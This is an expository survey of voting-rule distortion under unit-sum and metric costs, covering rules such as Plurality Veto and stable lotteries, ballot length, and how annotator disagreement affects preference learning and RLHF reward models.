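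Average-case analysis does not always give better bounds than worst-case analysis. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) defines average distortion as the expected welfare of the best alternative divided by the expected welfare of the winner. It shows that every rule that uses only rankings can have an average distortion of order m, so picking an alternative at random is almost as good as any other such rule. Average distortion cannot be this high for every distribution, because when utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random alternative achieves at least half the best welfare on average. The bound must therefore come from distributions in which a few enormous utilities outweigh all the rest, since these utilities cannot be identified from rankings.

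*The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) uses the winner's welfare divided by the best possible welfare, the inverse of the usual ratio, and looks for the rule that maximises its expected value on every profile. Inverting the ratio does not change which rule is best in the worst case, but it can change which is best on average.

Standard analyses of distortion also assume that voters always rank alternatives in order of utility. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lets rankings depend partly on chance, which can reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose half of a large electorate is indifferent between a and b and the other half values only b. In the standard worst case, every indifferent voter ranks a first, and the vote is tied. If the indifferent voters choose at random instead, b wins by about three to one.

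### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The unit-sum assumption gives every voter the same total utility, much as an election gives everyone one vote. But people do not always have the same amount at stake. In a vote on where to build a waste dump, the assumption gives someone who would have to move house the same total utility as someone with a mild opinion about the view.

The assumption also makes utilities depend on the list of alternatives. Suppose two voters care only about a, while five others like only b and c, and like them equally. Then b has a total utility of 2.5 and a has 2. Adding d, which the five like as much as b and c, lowers b's total to 5/3 and makes a the best alternative, although nobody has changed their mind about a or b.

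Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes utilities exist, can be compared between people, and that maximising their sum is the right goal. They say that each assumption fails in some settings, but that all three hold at least approximately in many, such as electronic commerce. The assumptions are plausible for a group choosing a film, but less so for a moral question, where some people would reject adding up satisfaction at all.

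Some results depend less on the exact normalisation. The proof for the stable lottery rule assumes only that no utility exceeds 1 and that each voter's utilities add up to at least 1. It therefore also covers the case where every voter values their favourite at 1. Under that assumption, adding d in the example above would not reduce the value of b.

Ebadian and colleagues also consider Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the voters' utilities. Multiplying one voter's utilities by ten scales the Nash welfare of every lottery equally, so comparisons between lotteries don't change and utilities don't need to be normalised. They prove that some rule has a distortion of at most 2(1 + ln 2m) by this measure, and that no rule can do better than order log m. However, Nash welfare is a different standard for what a group should want, since it is zero if even one voter gets nothing. A third approach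 keeps the sum but replaces utilities with distances in a shared space, which puts everyone on the same scale and, as Shah notes, makes normalisation unnecessary.

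## Distortion when costs are distances

In 2015 Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl proposed measuring what voters lose by distance. In their model, voters and alternatives are points in one space, and a voter's cost for an alternative is the distance between them. Voters rank the alternatives from nearest to farthest. The rule sees only the rankings and tries to pick an alternative with a low total cost. Its metric distortion is the largest possible value, over all profiles and all distances consistent with them, of

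(total cost of the winner) ÷ (lowest total cost of any alternative).

As before, the cost of a lottery is its expected cost. The distances can come from any space in which they are non-negative, are the same in both directions and obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly from x to z is never longer than going through y. One special case is preferences over tax rates, where each voter has an ideal point on a line.

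### What the triangle inequality adds

Let D be the distance between two alternatives a and b. By the triangle inequality, each voter's costs for a and b differ by at most D and add up to at least D. If one voter is close to a and far from b, then D is large, so nobody else can be close to both. Distances therefore rule out the worst cases for unit-sum utilities, which combined a passionate group with an indifferent one that lost almost nothing either way.

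Suppose a share s of the n voters prefer a to b, and let D be the distance between a and b. Each of these voters is at least D/2 from b, so b's total cost is at least snD/2. Electing a instead of b adds at most D to the cost of each other voter and nothing to the cost of a's supporters, so a's total cost exceeds b's by at most (1 − s)nD. Therefore a's total cost is at most 2/s − 1 times b's. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gives this argument for a majority, where s is at least 1/2 and the factor is at most 3. A Condorcet winner's total cost is therefore at most three times the minimum, however many alternatives there are. With unit-sum utilities, by contrast, a Condorcet winner may have zero utility for every voter.

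No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. Suppose one voter prefers a to b, another prefers b to a, and the rule elects b. The candidates could be four units apart, with the first voter at a and the second halfway between them, where either ranking is consistent. The voters' total distance is then 0 + 2 = 2 to a and 4 + 2 = 6 to b, three times as much. If the rule elects a, the mirror image gives the same ratio.

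The example also gives a lower bound on the distortion of lotteries. Any lottery gives at least one of the two alternatives a probability of 1/2 or more. If that alternative is the one that costs 6, the expected cost is at least 4, so the distortion is at least 2. A coin toss achieves exactly 2 on this profile. With unit-sum utilities, the same two ballots gave a distortion of 3 for a deterministic rule and 1.5 for a coin toss.

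### Deterministic rules

With m alternatives, at least 1/m of voters rank plurality's winner first, so the formula above limits its distortion to 2m − 1, or 19 with ten alternatives. Plurality reaches this limit in the following example. Each of ten alternatives has a tenth of the first places, and a wins the tie-break. The other nine alternatives and all their supporters are at one point, a is two units away, and a's supporters are halfway between. For every ten voters, the distances to a total 1 + 9 × 2 = 19, while the distances to any other alternative total 1.

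The Borda rule has the same limit. A voter who prefers a to b gives a at most m − 1 points more than b, and every other voter gives b at least one point more than a. If a's score is at least as high as b's, at least 1/m of the voters must prefer a to b. A similar placement of voters and candidates reaches a distortion of 2m − 1.

Copeland's rule does much better, with a distortion of 5 for any number of alternatives, as Anshelevich and his co-authors proved. A Copeland winner a may lose to some b, but it then beats or ties a third alternative c that beats or ties b. Applying the factor of 3 twice gives only 9. A better bound comes from two inequalities in Frank and Peters (2026), *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*. Suppose voter i prefers a to c and voter j prefers c to b. Then:

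- i's cost for a is at most i's cost for b plus twice j's cost for b;
- j's cost for a is at most twice i's cost for b plus three times j's cost for b.

The total distance from i and j to a is at most five times their total distance to b. At least half the voters have i's preference and at least half have j's, so we can pair voters in this way. We pair any voter who has both preferences with one who has neither, and the total distance from such a pair to a is at most three times their total distance to b. Frank and Peters also prove a bound of 5 for a very simple rule, which finds the smallest r such that some alternative is among the top r of at least half the voters, and elects that alternative.

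In 2019 Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang reduced the bound to 2 + √5, about 4.24, with a variant of Copeland's rule. Their winner needs enough support against every rival, either directly or through one intermediate alternative. They set the thresholds to suit these two cases instead of using simple majorities.

In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah achieved a distortion of 3 with a rule called Plurality Matching. An alternative a can win under this rule if every voter v can be assigned a partner u such that v likes a at least as much as u's favourite. Each voter must serve as a partner exactly once, and voters may be their own partners. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) summarises the proof, whose hard part is showing that at least one alternative always meets this condition.

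The bound itself takes a few lines. Let f be u's favourite and b any alternative.

1. Since v likes a at least as much as f, v's cost for a is at most v's cost for f.
2. Going from v to f through b, v's cost for f is at most v's cost for b plus the distance from b to f.
3. Going from b to f through u, that distance is at most u's cost for b plus u's cost for f, which is at most twice u's cost for b.

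So v's cost for a is at most v's cost for b plus twice u's cost for b. Every voter appears once as v and once as u, so summing over all voters shows that the total cost of a is at most three times the total cost of b.

Plurality Matching needs the voters' full rankings of all the alternatives at once. In *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, Lin and Wang (2026) report that no deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below 3.1828 if it uses only the share of voters who prefer each alternative to each other one. They also give the best method known for this setting, which guarantees 1 + 2√2, about 3.83. Ghasemi and colleagues show that if alternatives arrive one at a time and the group can't return to one it has rejected, no deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below √13, about 3.61, even with three alternatives.

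### Plurality Veto

In 2022, Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe found a much simpler rule with the same guarantee of 3. Under Plurality Veto, each alternative starts with one point for each voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns, and each removes one point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points. The last alternative to run out of points wins. With n voters, there are n points and n vetoes, so the final veto removes the final point.

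Take the election with four ABC, three CBA and two BCA voters, and let them vote in that order.

| Voters | Alternative they veto | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| First three ABC voters | C | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Fourth ABC voter | B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Three CBA voters | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First BCA voter | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second BCA voter | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth ABC voter would have preferred to veto C, but C has no points left. B is the last candidate to run out of points, so B wins. Since B still had points at every turn, each voter vetoed either B or a candidate they like less than B. Each veto therefore matches the voter to somebody's first-place vote as Plurality Matching requires, and the proof above applies.

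The order of voting makes no difference here. A has four points and five voters rank it last, so their vetoes will eliminate it. C is eliminated for the same reason, with three points and four voters who rank it last. In other elections the order can change the winner. Kizilkaya and Kempe later removed this dependence on order by letting everyone veto at the same time, at a steady rate. Rossi explains that this version can declare a tie between two alternatives even when every voter prefers the same one. He fixes this by giving every alternative an extra starting weight too small to raise the distortion.

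The formula 2/s − 1 and a direct calculation for C give the distortion of each possible winner on this profile. The last column repeats the figures for unit-sum utilities.

| Winner | Metric distortion | Distortion with unit-sum utilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 4 |
| B | 2.6 | 7 |
| C | 2.71 | 5 |

B goes from worst to best when costs are distances. In B's worst case, the four ABC voters are at A, B and C are together two units away, and the other five voters are halfway between, so B costs 13 and A costs 5. C's worst case fits on a line, with B in the middle and A and C one unit to either side. The ABC voters are halfway between A and B, the CBA voters are halfway between B and C, and the BCA voters are at B, so C costs 9.5 and B costs 3.5. The metric model agrees with Borda and Condorcet about this election, and most people would probably find its ordering more sensible. That is some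 evidence for the model, though it comes from only one small election.

### Protecting minorities

A rule that aims for a low total cost can leave a minority with an outcome it detests. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) studies a family of rules that accept a somewhat higher total cost to prevent this. Each voter gives one point to each of their top k alternatives and later casts k vetoes. With k = 1, the rule is Plurality Veto except in how it handles ties. If more than a share s/k of the voters put the same s alternatives at the bottom of their ballots, none of those alternatives can win.

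With ten alternatives, the guarantees are:

| k | Share of voters who can block a shared last choice | Metric distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no guarantee | 3 |
| 2 | more than 1/2 | 5 |
| 5 | more than 1/5 | 11 |
| 10 | more than 1/10 | 19 |

The distortion is 2k + 1 until k reaches m − 1, and then stops rising. A group that wants any tenth of its members to be able to block the option they all like least must therefore accept the same worst case as under plurality. If the group cares about the worst-off voter's distance instead of the total distance, the distortion is 3 for every k, so the extra protection neither raises nor lowers it. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave open why the two ways of describing minority protection conflict.

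### Randomised rules

Random dictatorship has a distortion of 3 − 2/n. The proof uses the same inequality as Plurality Matching. If the rule draws voter u, then for any candidate b, every other voter's cost for u's favourite is at most their own cost for b plus twice u's cost for b. Averaging over all possible draws gives the bound. For a large electorate, this distortion is no better than that of the best deterministic rule.

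No rule can guarantee a distortion below 3 if it is a lottery that depends only on head-to-head totals, as maximal lotteries do, or if it always elects some voter's favourite. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) recounts these barriers and how researchers overcame them. Moses Charikar and others were the first to do so, in 2024, with a rule whose distortion is about 2.753. Their rule sometimes uses a maximal lottery and otherwise picks a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite within Munagala and Wang's set. Maximal lotteries do badly only when the distances have a particular structure, and the other part of the rule does well in those cases, so the mixture has a lower distortion than either part alone.

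Fabian Frank (*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, 2026) and Qilin Ye independently lowered the bound to 2.5 in August 2026. Both toss a coin to choose between a maximal lottery and a lottery based on simultaneous vetoes. The second lottery picks each alternative with a probability proportional to its average score during the vetoing.

The two-voter example shows that no lottery can guarantee a distortion below 2, and researchers once conjectured that 2 was achievable. Two teams disproved this. Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan proved the stronger result in 2022, showing that no lottery can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1126 when there are many alternatives.

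### Stable lotteries

The latest bounds come from stable lotteries, which also gave the best unit-sum guarantee, though there the lottery was over committees. Here it is over single alternatives. A randomly chosen voter picks their favourite among k draws from the lottery and one challenger. The lottery is stable if no challenger wins with probability above 1/(k + 1), with ties between copies of the same alternative broken at random. When k = 1, a stable lottery is a maximal lottery. As k grows, the challenger has to beat almost everything the lottery contains, so only voters' top choices matter, and the rule approaches random dictatorship.

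Suppose there are only two alternatives, a and b, and 60 percent of voters prefer a. For k = 2, the stable lottery elects a with probability 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8. We can find the lottery's distortion by comparing its expected cost with the cost of a and with the cost of b. The cost of a is at most 7/3 times that of b, and the cost of b is at most 4 times that of a.

| Rule | Chance of a | Ratio if b is best | Ratio if a is best | Distortion |
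|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 2.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Stable lottery, k = 2 | 80% | 2.07 | 1.6 | 2.07 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The maximal lottery gives all the weight to the majority, and random dictatorship gives the minority too much weight for a decision measured by total cost. The stable lottery falls between them. Cai and colleagues prove that over all elections its distortion is 7/3, about 2.33, for both k = 2 and k = 3, and that it rises towards 3 for larger k. With k = 2, the rule depends only on how often each alternative is the favourite in each group of three, and no rule limited to that information has lower distortion.

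Shah makes the number of draws random as well. His rule, published in August 2026, uses 1, 2, 9 or 10 draws with fixed probabilities, and the challenger's chance of winning must not exceed the average of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of draws. A single lottery has to meet this condition and be chosen before the number of draws is known, so mixing the stable lotteries for 1, 2, 9 and 10 draws does not work. Small numbers of draws make the lottery respond to alternatives that do well in ordinary head-to-head votes, and large numbers make it respond to those that many voters rank near the top. The rule's distortion is at most 2.1441, and Shah proves that no other choice of probabilities for the number of draws can bring it below 2.136.

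If a voter prefers the challenger to a share r of the lottery, the challenger beats k draws with probability r^k. In September 2026 Cai and colleagues replaced r^k in this game with other functions that never fall as r increases, and designed one that gives a distortion of at most 2.1248, the lowest known. They also showed that no function of this kind can achieve less than 2.1232. Closing the remaining gap to 2.1126 will therefore take a different sort of rule, or a proof that 2.1126 cannot be achieved.

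AI models did much of this mathematics. Shah reports that he obtained all the proofs in his paper using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with significant guidance from him, and that he checked them himself. Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to the same model and later to GPT-6 Astra. Both papers are very recent, and both rely on a computer to verify long lists of inequalities that few readers will check by hand. Shah's check uses exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. Cai and colleagues also used Lean to verify slightly sharper bounds for their family of rules, 2.12465 and 2.12466. The results look sound on this evidence, and the 7/3 bound for k = 2 has a conventional proof of a few pages.

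A random voting rule with a low expected cost can still pick a bad alternative. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) show in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* that every alternative with a positive probability under a maximal lottery has a cost at most about 8.12 times the minimum. They also prove that organisers can keep the expected cost below 3 times the minimum by publishing a short list of alternatives, possibly with repeats, and drawing from it with equal chances. The list's maximum length does not depend on the number of voters or alternatives, but the proof guarantees only a tiny improvement on 3.

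### Voters who choose noisily

All these bounds assume that voters rank alternatives exactly by distance. Mohak Goyal and Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar have studied what happens when rankings depend partly on chance, with nearer alternatives more likely to come first. This randomness can greatly increase distortion. Suppose every voter is 1 unit from b and 10 units from each of 100 other alternatives, and the chance of ranking an alternative first is inversely proportional to the square of its distance. Then b has a weight of 1 and the others have a combined weight of 100 × 0.01 = 1, so each voter has only a 50% chance of ranking b first. Random dictatorship therefore elects one of the distant alternatives half the time, and its expected cost is 5.5 times the minimum.

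Copeland's rule almost certainly elects b in a large electorate, because a voter picks b over a distant alternative about 99 percent of the time in any head-to-head contest. Without noise, random dictatorship has a better distortion guarantee than Copeland's rule (3 versus 5), but it depends on a single ballot, so it cannot average out mistakes.

Noise can also reveal indifference, as it does with unit-sum utilities. The lower bound of 3 depends on all voters midway between two alternatives favouring the same one, which is very unlikely in a large electorate if they choose at random.

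### When opinions are not distances

Ten people are choosing between two meeting rooms. Nine slightly prefer the upstairs room, which costs each of them 1, to the ground-floor room, which costs each of them 2. The tenth uses a wheelchair and cannot get upstairs, so the upstairs room costs them 100 and the ground-floor room costs them 1. The upstairs room wins by nine votes to one, but its total cost is 109, which is 5.7 times the ground-floor room's 19. Under the metric model, an alternative with 90 percent support costs at most 1.22 times as much as its rival.

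The costs in this example are not distances. If they were, the triangle inequality would limit the tenth person's cost for the upstairs room to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the length of the route through the ground-floor room and any of the other people. In a spatial model, if one person is much closer to one room than to the other, the rooms must be far apart, so nobody can be close to both. But here the rooms differ enormously for one person and hardly at all for the rest. The same pattern appears whenever a decision affects a need, a right or a risk that only some people have. It may be less common when people disagree about a general direction, such as how much a government should spend.

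Ratios of costs are meaningful only if the zero point is meaningful, and a ranking does not determine the zero point. For example, adding 50 to every cost makes the costs satisfy the triangle inequality. The total cost is then 609 for the upstairs room and 519 for the ground-floor room, a ratio of 1.17, which is within the bound. But the person in the wheelchair is still outside, and the difference in total cost is still 90.

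Cai and colleagues defend the framework on other grounds. Because the rule has to do well whatever the distances are, without access to them, they see low distortion more as evidence that the rule does not behave unreasonably than as a claim that opinions form a space. This is a fair reason to prefer Plurality Veto to plurality, but it does not justify telling a real group that its decision is within a factor of 3 of the best one.

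In 2023 Gkatzelis, Mohamad Latifian and Shah found both deterministic and randomised rules that come close to the best guarantees in both models at once, which helps designers who don't know which model fits their voters. Shah notes that a rule designed for one model can perform poorly in the other, as the maximal lottery does with unit-sum utilities.

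## What different ballots reveal

The guarantees in the last two sections apply when voters submit rankings. Organisers can use other ballots, and some short ones give better welfare guarantees than a full ranking. We can measure a ballot's length in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 100 alternatives, a voter needs 7 bits to name a favourite and 525 to rank them all.

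The table gives the lowest distortion that a deterministic rule can guarantee with 100 alternatives.

| Ballot | Bits per voter | Unit-sum utilities | Metric costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | 7 | 2,451 to 10,000 | 199 |
| Ranking of the top ten | 66 | 2,451 to 10,000 | at least 19 |
| Full ranking | 525 | 2,451 to 10,000 | 3 |

With unit-sum utilities, the extra 518 bits in a full ranking improve the guarantee by at most a factor of about four, but with metric costs, every extra place that voters rank can improve it. If voters rank only their top t alternatives, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 2m/t − 1. For the top ten, suppose each tenth of the voters lists a different block of ten alternatives. If all the alternatives in each block are at the same point, we can treat each block as a single alternative, and the earlier example in which plurality has a distortion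 of 19 applies.

Approval ballots can guarantee lower distortion than rankings when each voter's utilities add up to 1 and voters use a common threshold. This is because an approval shows that an alternative is worth something to the voter, which a second place does not. Suppose each voter approves every alternative worth at least 1/m to them, their average utility, and the alternative with the most approvals wins. If the winner has A approvals, its welfare is at least A/m. Any other alternative has at most A approvals, each worth at most 1, and is worth less than 1/m to everyone else, so its welfare is at most A + (n − A)/m. Every voter approves at least one alternative, so A is at least n/m, and the distortion is at most 2m − 1. With 100 alternatives, a 100-bit approval ballot therefore guarantees a distortion of at most 199, while a ranking, which takes five times as many bits, cannot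 guarantee less than 2,451.

### Messages of limited length

In 2019 Mandal, Procaccia, Shah and Woodruff asked what voters could achieve with any message of a given length, assuming unit-sum utilities. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) explains that such a procedure can use randomness at two stages, when voters compute their messages and when the rule picks a winner. Elicitation is deterministic if a voter's utilities alone determine the message, and randomised if chance also plays a part, for instance by deciding which question each voter answers.

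Shah reports that the 2019 paper and a 2020 sequel found the best possible trade-off between distortion and bits per voter, up to logarithmic factors. With m alternatives, a distortion of d takes about m/d bits per voter with deterministic elicitation and about m/d³ with randomised elicitation. For 100 alternatives and a distortion of 4, that is 25 bits and 1.6 bits. These figures are too rough to justify a two-bit ballot, because the missing factors can be large. Anshelevich and colleagues describe the deterministic rule in the 2019 paper as needing a number of bits proportional to m log(d log m)/d, which is about 118 in this example, using base-2 logarithms and leaving out any constant factor.

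A simple scheme shows where m/d comes from. Each voter lists their 25 favourites among 100 alternatives with a utility for each, and the rule elects the alternative with the highest reported total, R. An alternative left off a voter's list is worth no more to them than the average of the 25 on it, so the unreported utility of any one alternative is at most 1/25 of everything the voters report. They report at most 100R in total, which makes this at most 4R. Adding reported utility of at most R, any alternative's welfare is at most 5R. The winner's is at least R, so the distortion is at most 5. The message is longer than 25 bits because identifying the listed alternatives takes 78 bits, plus a few for a rough value of each. Rounding the values raises the distortion somewhat.

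Full rankings cannot match the target of 4. With 100 alternatives, even the best lottery based on rankings has a distortion of at least 5.7.

Organisers could instead keep the ranking and add value queries, which ask a voter for the exact utility of one alternative. Even one query per voter helps a lot. One rule has each voter report the value of their favourite, and the alternative with the highest reported total wins. No alternative can be worth more than the sum of all the reports, which is at most m times the winner's total, so the distortion is at most m, or 100 in this example. This holds even if utilities do not add up to 1. Georgios Amanatidis and others showed that a few queries can greatly reduce distortion. According to Shah, he and Soroush Ebadian later achieved a distortion of order m^(1/q) with q queries per voter, when there are at least as many voters as alternatives. Ignoring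 constants, that is 10 for two queries and about 3 for four.

The number of bits in a ballot doesn't measure the effort of answering. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) points out that saying whether a preference is strong or weak is often easier than reporting a utility, and that many preference datasets already include this information. Voters also have a reason to exaggerate if they know that the utilities they report decide the outcome.

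### Fewer bits in more rounds

When preferences are modelled as distances between voters and alternatives, voters can send fewer bits by answering in stages. The Plurality Veto rule guarantees a distortion of at most 3, and each voter only names a favourite and casts one veto, which takes 14 bits with 100 alternatives. But each voter must see the earlier vetoes before casting their own, so a million voters need about a million rounds.

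Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, limit the number of rounds. With 100 alternatives and three rounds, their method works like this:

1. Everyone names a favourite (7 bits), and voters with the same favourite form a group.
2. The organisers combine the groups ten at a time. Within each combination, voters rank the ten favourites (22 bits), and Plurality Veto picks one of them.
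3. Everyone ranks the ten survivors (22 bits), and Plurality Veto picks the winner.

Each voter sends 51 bits, and the distortion is at most 5. With r rounds, the bound is 2r − 1. The proof for Plurality Veto shows that the winner's total distance from the voters is at most twice any rival's total distance plus the voters' total distance from their favourites among the remaining alternatives. That second amount is at most the total distance from the previous round's winners, so each round after the first adds 2 to the bound. Two rounds are enough for a distortion of at most 3, but voters may have to rank all 100 alternatives in the second round.

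Chen and colleagues also discuss approval voting with metric costs. Frank and Peters proved that approval ballots can guarantee a distortion of 2 + √5, about 4.24, if voters first see a poll of everyone's favourites. A single round without a poll is much more limited. David Kempe proved that if all voters encode their preferences in b bits in the same way, a deterministic rule has distortion at least of order m/b.

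Another way to collect less information is to ask only a random sample of voters for full rankings. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021) shows that, to get a distortion of at most 3 + ε with high probability, the sample size must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε². This holds even with two alternatives, because a small sample can easily miss a narrow majority.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

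Language model developers often work with much shorter ballots. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets usually omit annotators' identities, so they may contain only one usable bit of information about each person.

Even an unlimited number of such comparisons may not show which answer has the higher welfare. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. In one population, everyone gets 0.07 more utility from answer a than from answer b. In another, 70 percent get 1 more from a, and 30 percent get 4 more from b. Answer a wins about 52 percent of comparisons in both populations, but its average utility is 0.07 higher than b's in the first and 0.5 lower in the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist unless the chance of choosing an answer is a linear function of the utility difference.

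*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) raises the problem that pooled choices need not follow the Bradley–Terry model even if each annotator's choices do. Suppose half the annotators are indifferent among three answers, while the other half value a above b by 4 and b above c by 4. Then a beats b 74 percent of the time, and b beats c equally often. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two figures predicts that a beats c 89 percent of the time, but the true figure is 75 percent. Such a misfit is evidence of hidden disagreement, but a developer who sees only two answers to a prompt cannot detect the misfit.

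The problem is worse for anyone who wants to favour equality. One measure that does this is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of people's utilities. If two answers have the same average utility, Nash welfare is higher for the one whose benefits are more evenly spread. The following populations extend an example from Halpern and colleagues.

| Population | Utility of a | Utility of b | Comparisons a wins | Nash welfare of a | Nash welfare of b |
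|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 2 for everyone | 2 for everyone | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Divided over b | 2 for everyone | 3 for half, 1 for half | 50% | 2 | 1.73 |
| Divided over a | 3 for half, 1 for half | 2 for everyone | 50% | 1.73 | 2 |

Average utility is 2 in every case, so maximising the sum does not favour either answer. Someone who maximises Nash welfare should choose a in the second population and b in the third, but the win rate is the same in both. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and when it comes from forcing them to choose. A button for "about equal" would identify the indifferent population but would not separate the other two, where everyone has a clear preference of the same strength. Separating those would require comparisons with other answers.

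### A second comparison

Slightly richer data can solve the problem if preferences have enough structure. Ge and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's known features, and that the weights have the same overall size for everyone. They also assume that organisers can produce two answers that differ in any chosen combination of features. Their main results apply to people who always choose the answer they prefer, but their results for several comparisons also cover people who sometimes choose the other one.

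Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights, and therefore the answer with the highest average utility. The organisers give each person a pair of answers that differ in a random direction, meaning a random combination of features. They record the direction if the person picks the first answer and zero otherwise. By symmetry, the expected record is proportional to the person's weights, so the average over many people is proportional to the average weights. This works only if the overall size of each person's weights is fixed, because then anyone who cares a lot about one feature must care less about the others, which comparisons on those features will show.

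One comparison per person cannot show how much people's weights vary. Suppose one population is evenly divided between people who want long answers and people who want short ones, and another is evenly divided over formality. Every comparison splits both populations equally. Two comparisons per person can distinguish them, if the first is between a long formal answer and a short informal one, and the second is between a long informal answer and a short formal one. People who care about length choose the long answer both times or the short one both times, while people who care about formality choose one long answer and one short one.

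Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution of weights, which makes it possible to maximise any welfare measure that depends on it. A single question about whether someone strongly prefers an answer also works, for almost any definition of "strongly". However, the amount of data needed may be impractical. Their upper bound on the number of people needed to estimate how weights vary together three at a time grows with d² for d features if each person makes three comparisons, but with (d + 1)¹¹ if each makes two. With ten features, these factors are 100 and 285 billion, though fewer people may be enough.

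Estimating Nash welfare can require much less data. If all utilities lie between 1 and 4, the average weights and the average products of pairs of weights are enough to estimate it to within about 4 percent. Asking each person for two comparisons is an efficient way to estimate these averages.

These results are theorems, and Ge and colleagues do not test them on people. The assumption about feature differences is hard to meet with text, because making an answer more formal usually changes other features too. Giving everyone weights of the same size rules out some people caring more than others, much as the unit-sum assumption does.

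Keertana Chidambaram, Karthik Seetharaman and Vasilis Syrgkanis also assume weighted sums of features, but they model choices with Bradley–Terry. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are also enough in that setting, under further structural conditions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* describes the richer data as ternary or ranking-based. The two descriptions are compatible because ranking three answers involves comparing three pairs.

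Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and others showed that asking annotators to pick the best of three answers also identifies almost everything about the distribution of utilities, given a suitable model of those utilities. Suppose annotators split equally between any two of the answers a, b and c. If opinions of the three are unrelated, each is the favourite of a third of annotators. But if a and c are near-copies that appeal to the same people, b is the favourite of half, and a and c are each the favourite of a quarter. Halpern and colleagues cite no test of either result on people.

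### Response times

Response times provide more information about annotators' preferences without requiring extra questions, because people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate equal to the utility difference between two answers. They choose one answer if the total reaches a boundary b, and the other if it reaches −b. Without response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With b = 1, someone with a utility difference of 3 takes on average a third as long as someone who is indifferent, so response times make it easy to distinguish an indifferent population from a passionately divided one.

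Echenique and colleagues prove that one timed choice from each anonymous annotator is enough to estimate the average utility difference, with an error that shrinks to zero as the data grow. If utilities are weighted sums of features, a developer can then pick the best answer, and the distortion approaches 1. The result depends on all annotators sharing the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious. If some are less cautious, their quick choices may be mistaken for strong preferences.

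A test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The aim was to use anonymous samples of these choices to recover the average of the weights fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 choices, the estimate based on response times was about 4 degrees from the target direction, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for the estimate based on choices alone. This is a modest improvement on a problem with only two features, and the target itself came from a model fitted to choices.

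Comparing two long answers is a different task, because people spend much of the time reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to allow for time not spent deciding, but reading time varies with the answers and the annotator. Standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times, so testing the method on AI answers will require new data.

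## The voting rule inside reward learning

When annotators disagree, the standard way of fitting a reward model to their comparisons works as a voting rule, which in the simplest case is the Borda count.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a reference policy, usually a pretrained language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. Three steps follow.

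1. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers repeat this with many prompts and many annotators.
2. Developers fit a reward model r to the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, an annotator picks x over y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. The best-fitting rewards are those that make the observed choices most likely. These are also the rewards that minimise the logistic loss, which is the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all comparisons.
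3. Developers train a new policy π to maximise its average reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that π gives. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if both answers have the same reward, 0.31 if the winner's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving the new policy away from π_ref. If training found the exact optimum, the policy would give each answer y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ).

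In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and others used this formula to remove the second step. Rearranging it gives r(x) − r(y) = τ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts the right-hand side into the logistic loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In the ideal case DPO and RLHF have the same solution, so the results below about an answer's reward also hold for the factor by which DPO raises or lowers that answer's probability.

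### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

Let P(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y. If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the data are unlimited, and the reward model can give each answer any reward, then the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda score.

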